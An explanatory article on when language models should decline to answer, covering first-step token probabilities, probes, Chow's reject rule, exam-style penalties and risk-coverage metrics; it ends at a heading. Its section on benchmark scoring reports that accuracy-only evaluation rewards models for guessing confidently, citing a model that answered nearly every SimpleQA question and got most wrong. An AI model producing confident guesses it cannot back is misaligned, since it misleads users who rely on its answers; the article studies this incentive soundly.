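# Deciding to abstain before generating: selective prediction and the first decoding step in language models

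## How a language model answers, and when it can decline

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. One remedy is to let it decline to answer. Statisticians have long studied predictors that can decline, and they call this selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. Researchers who work on language models usually call it abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of that work, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. In the survey, abstention is a matter of degree, so a statement of ignorance followed by a guess counts as partial abstention.

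A language model can decline before generating any text, partway through an answer, or after a finished answer fails a further check. Declining early takes little computation, but waiting provides more evidence for the decision. How much more depends on how the model generates text.

### From prompt to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The lists at every stage are called hidden states. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) mainly studies, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt matters most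 here because the model uses it to compute the next token.

That computation is short. Every token v in the vocabulary has a vector u(v) of its own, and the model multiplies it with the final hidden state h to get a score, the logit: z(v) = h · u(v), in the form that Ruscio and Thompson (2026) use in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

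p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At T = 1, a token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

The model picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until it produces a special token that marks the end. The prompt and the tokens produced so far are called the prefix. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after excluding the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least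 p. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended settings for Qwen3's reasoning mode as a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95.

### The first decoding step and the first answer token

The first decoding step is the computation that turns the prompt into probabilities for the first output token. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, print part of the result for a factual question whose correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral:

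| Candidate first token | Probability | Where it leads |
|--|--|--|
| Mos | 0.312 | a competing, wrong answer |
| Saint | 0.244 | the correct answer |
| C | 0.131 | the correct answer, under another accepted name |
| St | 0.115 | the correct answer, abbreviated |
| everything else | 0.198 | mostly other answers |

Greedy decoding picks "Mos" and goes wrong, although about half of the probability is on tokens that begin the correct answer. Sampling at temperature 1 would start correctly about half the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises the share of "Mos" among the four named tokens from 39 to 52 per cent, more than the three correct openings combined. Even a correct opening doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since "Adam" begins both Adam Smith and Adam Levine. The tokens that begin "I don't know" are in the same vocabulary and ranked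 alongside the others, so the model declines by the same mechanism it uses to answer.

In this example, the model replies with a bare name, so the first output token already carries part of the answer. Often the answer starts later. If the model has to reply in a complete sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", the first decoding step yields only "The", and the first answer token comes five words later. Base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, delay the answer even when the prompt calls for a short one. Yeom and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3.5 put 96 to 99 per cent of its first-step probability on a line break. This high probability concerns only layout, so it doesn't indicate whether the answer will be right.

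Ruscio and Thompson faced the same problem, so they put three worked examples at the start of every prompt and studied a model only if more than 70 per cent of its fully correct answers began with an answer token. In their eight main models, between 96.3 and 100 per cent did. Without such a check, a study of the first token may be measuring punctuation instead of the start of an answer.

A token that contains no part of the answer can still affect which answer the model gives. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, asked Google's PaLM 2 whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Greedy decoding began with the actor's name and ended with "odd", which is wrong. When they made the model start with its fourth-ranked token and decoded greedily from there, it wrote "1964, an even year". The commitment step is the step at which an output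 settles on a particular answer. This is usually the first decoding step when an instruction-tuned model answers a short question, but it may come thousands of tokens later when a model writes out long reasoning before answering.

### Measuring confidence

A confidence score is any number used to rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct. The probability of 0.312 on "Mos" can serve as one. So can the negative entropy of the first-step probabilities, because entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A third option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

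A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and others in which the percentages that models wrote out were too high. A badly calibrated score can still put answers in the right order. Ordering is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every calibrated score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. Good ordering is enough for a system that only has to find its least reliable answers, but a rule such as "answer only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.7" also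 needs calibration.

In another paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how well the entropy at the first token predicts whether a short factual answer will be correct. Across 16 open models, the AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85 on English questions. An AUROC of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time, while at 0.6 entropy is not much use for telling them apart.

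A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers. To turn it into a score, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a typical method. The model reads each prompt once without generating anything, and the experimenters record the hidden state at the last prompt token. They fit a logistic regression to these hidden states, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. They then score questions they did not use for fitting. On UMWP, a collection of maths word problems, some of which have no answer, a probe of this type reached an AUROC of 0.948.

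Figures that high are somewhat suspect. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) notes that SelfAware, a popular dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, draws the two kinds from different sources, so their vocabulary differs and a probe may learn that difference. A probe trained on SelfAware and tested on plain factual questions about real and invented countries, where the wording matched, had an AUROC of 0.76. Training on the country questions and testing on SelfAware gave 0.64. Something beyond word choice carried over, though less than the scores within a single dataset would suggest. Even a sound probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not whether the model uses it to pick a token.

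### Three reasons to decline

An AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, and the groups vary between experiments in this field. Some experiments separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while others separate correct from wrong answers. The groups differ because there are different reasons for a model to decline.

Some questions have no answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions and groups them into six kinds: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the facts have changed since training, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a needed detail, or the intent is unclear. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed in milligrams per kilogram. Improving the model's memory would not help it answer, because the question omits the dog's weight.

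A question may also have a good answer that this model would get wrong. The error then depends on the model as well as the question, and a larger model might answer correctly. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks classify the question, so their categories stay the same whichever model is tested.

Finally, a request may be harmful, in which case the model should refuse however much it knows. Wen and colleagues also count this as abstention. It is better to call it a safety refusal and treat it separately, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, because a bomb-making request is most dangerous when the model can answer it accurately, so the reason to refuse is not doubt about correctness.

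The reasons for declining can be hard to separate in practice. Itai and colleagues built matched pairs of prompts for all three. For ambiguity, they ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, then add "2006" to make clear which film they mean. For harm, they pair a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a harmless one for a tutorial on planning meals. For the limits of a model's knowledge, they ask who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie* and pair this with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*, which is answerable. But *Starlight Reverie* does not exist, so the question belongs with those that have no answer. It can represent a gap in a model's knowledge only if the model treats an invented novel the way it treats a real but obscure one.

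*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of non-existent concepts, gives that assumption some support. It reports that behaviour on these concepts is a reliable proxy for behaviour on rare real ones. But rare concepts are only part of the problem. In the Saint Basil's example, the model placed half its probability on the correct answer and still got it wrong, and a question about an invented novel cannot reproduce that failure. Invented things also do not represent unanswerable questions in general. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that confidence in the output separated questions about invented countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, but did no better than chance on real-world questions with false premises, which models answered confidently.

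A result on unanswerable questions may not hold for answerable ones that the model would get wrong, and can even be misleading about them. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable, and no separate class for solvable maths problems that are too hard for the model. A model that sensibly declines such a problem therefore looks over-cautious under this scoring.

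Results on safety refusals apply even less well to refusals based on missing knowledge. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts and trained probes on six models. Probes trained to detect harmful requests also detected questions beyond the model's knowledge, with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. Probes trained on questions beyond the model's knowledge detected harmful requests with an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. The two kinds of refusal evidently share some mechanisms, but not enough for evidence about one to settle questions about the other. Here too, the "knowledge" prompts mostly concerned things that do not exist or that nobody could verify.

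### Four moments at which to decide

In the formal scheme of Wen and colleagues, answerability depends on the prompt alone, while confidence depends on both the prompt and the response. This suggests that some reasons to abstain are present before the model starts generating, while others may arise only as it generates. If an answer requires a dog's weight and the prompt omits it, the information is missing from the start. But whether the model will make a mistake in the ninth line of a proof may not be settled until it reaches that line.

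A system can use the prompt alone to decide whether to answer. A separate classifier can screen the question before the main model runs, or a probe can read the main model's hidden state once it has processed the prompt. Either check needs at most one pass over the prompt, and the user sees no part of a failed attempt. However, neither can examine the answer, because it hasn't been generated yet. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Quit* that the prompt often reveals little about which line of reasoning the model will take or where it might fail, especially when sampling makes the path random.

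**From the first-step probabilities.** The model continues the same pass to the output and ranks its candidate first tokens. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ranking to one number, the commit-abstain margin, which is the highest logit among tokens that open an answer minus the highest among tokens that open a phrase such as "I don't know". In one of the paper's examples the margin is 3.25, which makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. This method needs negligibly more computation than a probe and no training. In principle, a good enough probe could recover any information in the logits, because the model computes them from the final hidden state.

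**During generation.** Each new token requires another pass through the model and extends the prefix. A monitor can check the prefix at one fixed position or at every token. Davidov and colleagues check at every token. A small network estimates the probability that the finished answer will be correct, and generation stops when the estimate drops below the value of declining. The network has only about 10,000 parameters, against billions in the model, so nearly all the computation goes into generating the tokens before the stop. *LEMON* (2026) also halts a model mid-response. Its monitor withholds the token that triggered the stop, but a user reading along has already seen everything before it.

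After the model has generated a full answer, a second process can grade it, check it or compare it with other attempts. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a simple version, in which the model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question, rates its confidence, and gives the answer only if the rating exceeds a set threshold. By this point the model has already done all the computation an answer requires, and comparing several attempts multiplies that computation. Davidov and colleagues cite findings that incorrect reasoning tends to run longer than correct reasoning, so the answers that most need withholding also tend to take the most computation.

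At any of these moments, the decision to decline depends on comparing an estimate of the answer's correctness with a threshold, which reflects how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The moments differ in how accurate the estimate is and how much computation declining can still save.

A model may largely settle whether to answer or abstain at the first decoding step. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, and the sign of the first-step margin agreed with what the model went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases. Yet on average 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions had a margin on the side of answering, so a model can commit early to the wrong choice. It remains unclear from these experiments how well the first step would identify answerable questions that the model is about to get wrong. It is harder still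 to say whether a model should decide at the first step, or whether the evidence that arrives later is worth waiting for.

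## Chow's rule: when declining costs less than answering

The designer of a system that can decline to answer must decide how much doubt justifies declining. The standard answer comes from research on character-recognition machines, which had to handle worn print and noise in their own circuits. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to these machines. The designer assigns a cost to each outcome, and the machine takes the action with the lowest expected cost, which may be declining to name the character.

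### Deriving the rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and a rejection costs d, between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the rejection cost to the error cost matters, so if a misread cheque costs 50 dollars to correct and a clerk can read it for 10 dollars, d is 0.2.

The system observes an input x. For each possible answer i it has a posterior probability p(i|x), the probability that i is correct given x. Answer i is wrong with probability 1 − p(i|x), and because an error costs 1, this is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable one. Write m(x) for its probability. Answering then costs 1 − m(x) on average, while declining costs d whatever the input, which gives Chow's rule:

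answer if m(x) ≥ 1 − d, and otherwise decline.

With only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so declining is never the better choice once d exceeds 0.5. It can still be the better choice for open questions, where even the most likely answer may have a probability below 0.5.

With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. Suppose the system's best answers to five questions have probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30 of being correct. Answering all five has an expected cost of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.65. Under the rule, the system answers the first two and declines the other three, which lowers the expected cost to 0.05 + 0.15 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.80. Declining all five would cost 1.00. However, answering the three declined questions would have produced 1.55 correct answers on average, along with 1.45 errors. Someone who needed those answers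 badly would set d higher.

The rule can also be stated in terms of value. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong one 0, and declining 1 − d, called the fallback value. The rule is then to answer when the probability of being correct is at least the fallback value, which is 0.8 in the example. Following the rule gives a total value of 0.95 + 0.85 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.20, compared with 3.35 for answering everything. Each total is 5 minus the corresponding cost, so the two forms always agree.

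### The trade between errors and rejections

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, asked what happens as the threshold moves. Let t be the highest error probability at which the system still answers, so that t = d under the optimal rule. Let R(t) be the share of all inputs that it declines and E(t) the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly. If t falls slightly, the system starts to decline inputs whose error probability is almost exactly t, and each of them takes away t expected errors. In symbols, dE = −t dR. Adding up these small changes from 0 to t gives Chow's relation:

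E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s) = ∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds − t R(t).

The five questions show the same thing in steps, if the system declines the least certain question first:

| Questions declined | Reject rate | Error rate, all questions | Error rate, answered questions | Total cost at d = 0.2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| none | 0% | 33% | 33% | 1.65 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 19% | 24% | 1.15 |
| 0.30, 0.55 | 40% | 10% | 17% | 0.90 |
| 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 | 60% | 4% | 10% | 0.80 |
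| all but 0.95 | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.85 |
| all | 100% | 0% | none answered | 1.00 |

The first rejection removes 14 percentage points of error and the fourth only 3. Total cost is lowest after the third rejection, because the fourth would remove less error than it costs. Chow's error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions. The fourth column shows risk, which divides by the number of answered questions instead. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

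The right-hand side of Chow's relation contains only reject rates, so an operator can run the system on unlabeled inputs, count the rejections at each threshold, and calculate the error rate from the counts. The result is accurate only if the posteriors are. An overconfident system declines too few inputs at every threshold, so the formula gives an error rate that is too low.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derive a limit on how often an optimal system declines. Each input it declines has an error probability above the threshold d, so d times the reject rate can't exceed the error rate the system would have if it answered everything. If that error rate is 5 per cent and d is 0.2, the optimal system declines at most a quarter of its inputs. A system that declines half of them either estimates its accuracy wrongly or uses the wrong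 threshold.

### When nobody can name the cost of declining

A hospital may not be able to say how many hours of a specialist's time it would spend to avoid one missed diagnosis, but it may know what error rate it can tolerate or how many cases its specialists can see. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of posing the problem. The cost-based version is Chow's, with a fixed penalty for each rejection. The bounded-improvement version caps risk and answers as many inputs as the cap allows. The bounded-coverage version minimizes risk while answering at least a given share of inputs.

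They prove that the same kind of strategy solves all three. For each input, the system computes the expected loss of its best answer, then answers if that loss is below a threshold and declines if it is above. If the loss equals the threshold, the system may have to choose at random whether to answer, with some fixed probability.

This follows from an exchange argument. Suppose a system answers a question with an error probability of 0.45 and declines an equally common one with an error probability of 0.15. Swapping the two decisions lowers the expected number of errors without changing coverage, so the original system was not optimal under any of the three versions. An optimal system must therefore answer questions with error probabilities up to some threshold and decline the rest, and the three versions differ only in where they set that threshold.

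A rejection cost, a coverage floor and a risk cap can lead to quite different numbers of answers. On the five questions, a rejection cost of 0.2 leads to two answers. A coverage floor of 60 per cent leads to three, with a risk of 17 per cent. A risk cap of 20 per cent allows those three and also lets the system answer the fourth question 40 per cent of the time, although its error probability is 0.45. A cap of 0.2 is much more permissive than a cost of 0.2 because the cap applies to the average, so the safest answers can offset doubtful ones.

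The proof also covers a predictor that doesn't always pick the best answer, which matters for language models. The threshold then applies to the expected loss of the answer the predictor would give. Any score that puts inputs in the same order will also work if the cutoff is set correctly. With a fixed cost and a calibrated score, the cutoff follows from d. In the other two versions, it depends on the mix of inputs and has to be estimated from data. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) studies a related problem, in which a classifier may decline only a limited share of inputs. Chow had already considered such a limit in 1957. The 2019 method uses labelled examples to estimate the posteriors and unlabelled ones to set the cutoff, since counting rejections doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

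### Right and wrong as two hypotheses

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2026) reaches the same ordering another way, by testing the hypothesis that the classifier is right on an input against the hypothesis that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of x among inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the best test is to answer when the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) is high enough. Of all the rules that reject the same share of correct answers, this one accepts the fewest wrong ones.

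Bayes' theorem connects the ratio to Chow's posterior. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, then

m(x)/(1 − m(x)) = a/(1 − a) × p_c(x)/p_w(x).

The left-hand side rises with m(x) and the right-hand side with the ratio, so m(x) and the ratio rank inputs identically. In the five-question example, a is 0.67, so Chow's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of about 2. The system should answer when the input is at least twice as typical of its successes as of its failures.

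A ratio is useful in practice because it can be estimated without calibrated probabilities. Heng and Soh show that the highest softmax probability is an optimal score if it is calibrated, but they also build scores that don't rely on calibration. One compares a new input's distance to training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to examples that it got wrong, using the classifier's internal features.

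Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the set of labels stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats has to recognise paintings of them. If only the frequency of different inputs changes, exact posteriors remain exact and Chow's threshold for a fixed cost still holds. But a cutoff chosen to give a certain coverage no longer gives it, because harder inputs now make up more of the total. In practice, the posteriors are estimated from the old inputs, so they may be badly wrong on the new ones.

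Heng and Soh's measure of ranking quality is 0 for a perfect ordering and about 1 for a random one. For the image classifier CLIP, the highest softmax probability scored 0.387 on average across ImageNet and six shifted variants. The gap between the two highest logits scored 0.200, and adding the distance comparison lowered this to 0.163. For a text classifier on shifted Amazon product reviews, the highest probability scored 0.401 and the best combination 0.387, a much smaller improvement than on images. The text classifier also had fixed labels, and Heng and Soh leave generative language models to future work.

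### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's derivation assumes that the system knows the posteriors. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) note in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* that these probabilities are difficult to estimate with deep neural networks. Language models add a complication because they assign probabilities to tokens, whereas Chow's m(x) is the probability of an answer in all its wordings. In the Saint Basil's example, no first token has a probability above 0.312, but the three that lead to the correct answer add up to 0.49. If d were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.4, so a system that compared single tokens with it would decline, while one that first added the probabilities of those three tokens would answer correctly.

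The wording of an answer is a poor substitute for the posterior probability that the answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models express doubt without being asked, found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Read as posterior probabilities, these figures give a hedged answer a 36 per cent chance of being correct and an unhedged one about 60 per cent. At d = 0.2, Chow's rule would decline both. The hedge would change the decision only if d lay between roughly 0.40 and 0.64, because only then would the rule's threshold fall between the two probabilities.

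Fumera and colleagues show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the posteriors contain estimation errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class and report better results on remote-sensing images.

Suppose, for example, that a system assigns 0.85 to its answers about dates, which are correct 60 per cent of the time, and 0.75 to its answers about capitals, which are correct 90 per cent of the time. With d = 0.2 and one question of each kind, a system using the usual threshold of 0.8 answers the date and declines the capital, for a total expected loss of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. With a different single threshold, it could answer both questions, for a loss of 0.5, or decline both, for a loss of 0.4, but it could not answer only the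 capital, because the date has the higher score. Separate thresholds of 0.9 for dates and 0.7 for capitals make this possible and reduce the expected loss to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

One adjusted threshold would be enough if the system were overconfident in the same way everywhere. Separate thresholds help when the overconfidence differs between groups and the designer can tell the groups apart. Telling them apart is easier with a few types of land cover in a satellite image than with the open-ended questions people ask a language model.

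The rule also needs known costs, but they can differ for every input. Cheng and colleagues write the rejection cost as c(x), which makes the threshold 1 − c(x). Errors also vary in seriousness. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry. When some wrong answers to a question are worse than others, the most probable answer may not be the best choice, and the system has to compare expected losses instead of error probabilities, as Franc and colleagues do.

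Chow's machine makes one decision per input, after it has received the whole character. A language model can still decline after it begins to answer, so the choice at the first decoding step is between declining immediately and continuing with the option to decline later.

### Exam marks and the incentive to guess

Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use Chow's rule in another form. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank 0, and a wrong answer −L, a candidate whose answer is correct with probability p expects p − L(1 − p) points. This is more than a blank earns only if p > L/(1 + L). A threshold of t therefore requires a penalty of L = t/(1 − t), the formula that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes to print in the instructions for each test question. Scoring of +1, 0 and −1 implies t = 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 (the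 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), and 0.9 requires 9.

The threshold t is the fallback value 1 − d, so the earlier d of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a penalty of 4 points per error. On the five questions, answering everything would score 3.35 − 4 × 1.65 = −3.25 points, while following the rule would score 1.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 1. An examiner could get the same behaviour by giving 0.8 points for a blank and none for an error.

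Ordinary accuracy deducts nothing for wrong answers, so L and t are both 0. In Chow's terms d is 1, because declining scores the same as being wrong, and any guess with some chance of success has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly on such scores, so they have a reason to prefer the model that guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors.

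In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and declines if the answers disagree. With GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy on SimpleQA from 0.49 to 0.42, but it also removed many errors, so the score under +1/0/−1 scoring rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Accuracy also fell and the score also rose for the other three models, from Google, xAI and Anthropic.

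When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because the procedure was different there, with the model choosing the better of its two answers instead of declining.

One objection is that benchmark scoring only partly explains hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so models would learn to sound sure even if every benchmark penalised errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. That proof does not make false answers unavoidable. As Kalai and colleagues reply in the preprint, a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to all others.

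The point about human raters is harder to dismiss. It fits the argument about incentives, since a rater who marks down an honest "I don't know" is also setting d too high, but it means changing the benchmarks would not be enough. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the more modest claim that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

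Stating the right penalty doesn't ensure good decisions either. The four models declined more often as the threshold stated in the prompt rose, but they overestimated their chance of being right and still answered too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, where declining every question would have scored zero.

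## Coverage, risk and how to compare abstaining systems

Exam marks with a fixed penalty rank systems for someone who accepts that penalty. A comparison that also serves people with other priorities needs two numbers: how often a system answers, and how often those answers are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The predictor f gives an answer f(x) to an input x. The selection function g decides whether the system answers, with g(x) = 1 for answering and g(x) = 0 for declining. Coverage and risk are then

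coverage = E[g(x)]

risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E is the average over inputs, y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss, usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A system that answers n of N test questions and gets k of them wrong has a coverage of n/N and a risk of k/n. The loss can take other values too. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends this flexibility for tasks where plain accuracy is a poor guide, for instance because one class is much more common than the others.

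Most systems build g from a confidence score and a threshold. The formulas for coverage and risk are the same no matter when the score is computed, so they allow a fair comparison between early and late decisions. However, they don't account for the computation saved by abstaining early.

### A risk-coverage curve by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists the answers from most to least confident, and each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that answer's confidence score.

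| Score | Answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.91 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.86 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.80 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.72 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.65 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.55 | right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Risk doesn't always rise with coverage on the risk-coverage curve these rows trace. A threshold of 0.72 gives twice the coverage and half the risk of a threshold of 0.91, so there is no reason to choose 0.91.

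Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), for which lower is better. Here it is the average of the ten risks, 0.222. The AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its scores rank right answers above wrong ones. If the same model had ranked all six right answers above all four wrong ones, the area would still be 0.113, because coverage above 60% has to include wrong answers. With random scores it would average 0.40. But a model that gets eight of ten right and scores its answers at random averages 0.20, which is better than 0.222 even though its scores are useless for deciding when to abstain.

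Subtracting the area for a perfect ranking leaves an excess of 0.109 in the example, but this excess still mixes accuracy with ranking quality. With random scores, which give no information about which answers are right, the excess averages 0.287 for a model that is right on six of ten questions and 0.09 for one that is right on nine.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object more strongly to the weight that the AURC gives to confident errors. The wrong answer at 0.91 enters the risk in eight of the ten rows, several of them with small denominators, and contributes 0.143 of the total 0.222. The wrong answer at 0.30 contributes 0.01. As a result, a system can be less accurate and worse at ranking and still get the better area:

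| | System A | System B |
|--|--|--|
| Positions of the wrong answers among ten | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.170 |

Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but a worse AURC. Only a few of the first method's 446 errors caused the worse AURC, and the photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabeled. So the AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

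Their alternative, the AUGRC in the last row, replaces risk with Chow's error rate over all questions and averages it over every level of coverage. For right-or-wrong scoring it has a simple form, with a for accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

For the ten answers, the AUROC is 0.792 and the formula gives 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. The first term comes from ranking errors, and the second would remain even with a perfect ranking. Doubling the result gives the chance that, of two randomly drawn answers, either both are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher score. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching the measure from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

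The AUGRC is the better summary of a method for general use, but the curve is more informative for a particular use. System A's most confident answer is wrong, so System B has the lower risk at any coverage up to 30 per cent. They tie at 40 and 50 per cent, and A has the lower risk above that. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the part of the range that matters.

### Comparing systems that answer different amounts

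Many papers on language models report a single score and no curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example in which the ranking of two models depends on the score used. One model answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right. The other answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05 per cent of all questions and the second to 8 per cent, so the first has the lower hallucination rate. But the second has the higher accuracy, because it answers 72 per cent of all questions correctly and the first only 4.95 per cent.

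Each metric implicitly assigns a fallback value to abstaining, on a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right answer is worth 1. Accuracy sets this value at 0, as in an exam without penalties. The hallucination rate sets it at 1, so a model can improve its rate by withholding answers at random. Accuracy minus hallucination rate sets it at 0.5. The first model scores higher only if the fallback value is above about 0.89, which corresponds to a penalty of more than 8 points per wrong answer when a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.

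That calculation shows which model is better to deploy as it stands, but not which is better at abstaining. If the second model answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was most confident about, it might also get 99 per cent of them right. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at matched coverage. They adjust one system's threshold until both systems answer the same number of questions, then compare the risks.

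This comparison requires at least one system with an adjustable threshold. A model trained to abstain on its own usually has a single coverage and a single risk, so the experimenter adjusts the other system's threshold until their coverage matches. If neither system is adjustable, they can be ranked only when one has both higher coverage and lower risk. Randomly withholding some of that system's answers would reduce its coverage to the other's without changing its expected risk, which would still be lower.

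At matched coverage, one system can have lower risk than another because its model knows more or because it is better at withholding wrong answers. The comparison is also noisier at low coverage. At five per cent coverage, a system answers only 50 questions on a 1,000-question test, so a single error changes its risk by two percentage points.

### Leading models as points in the plane

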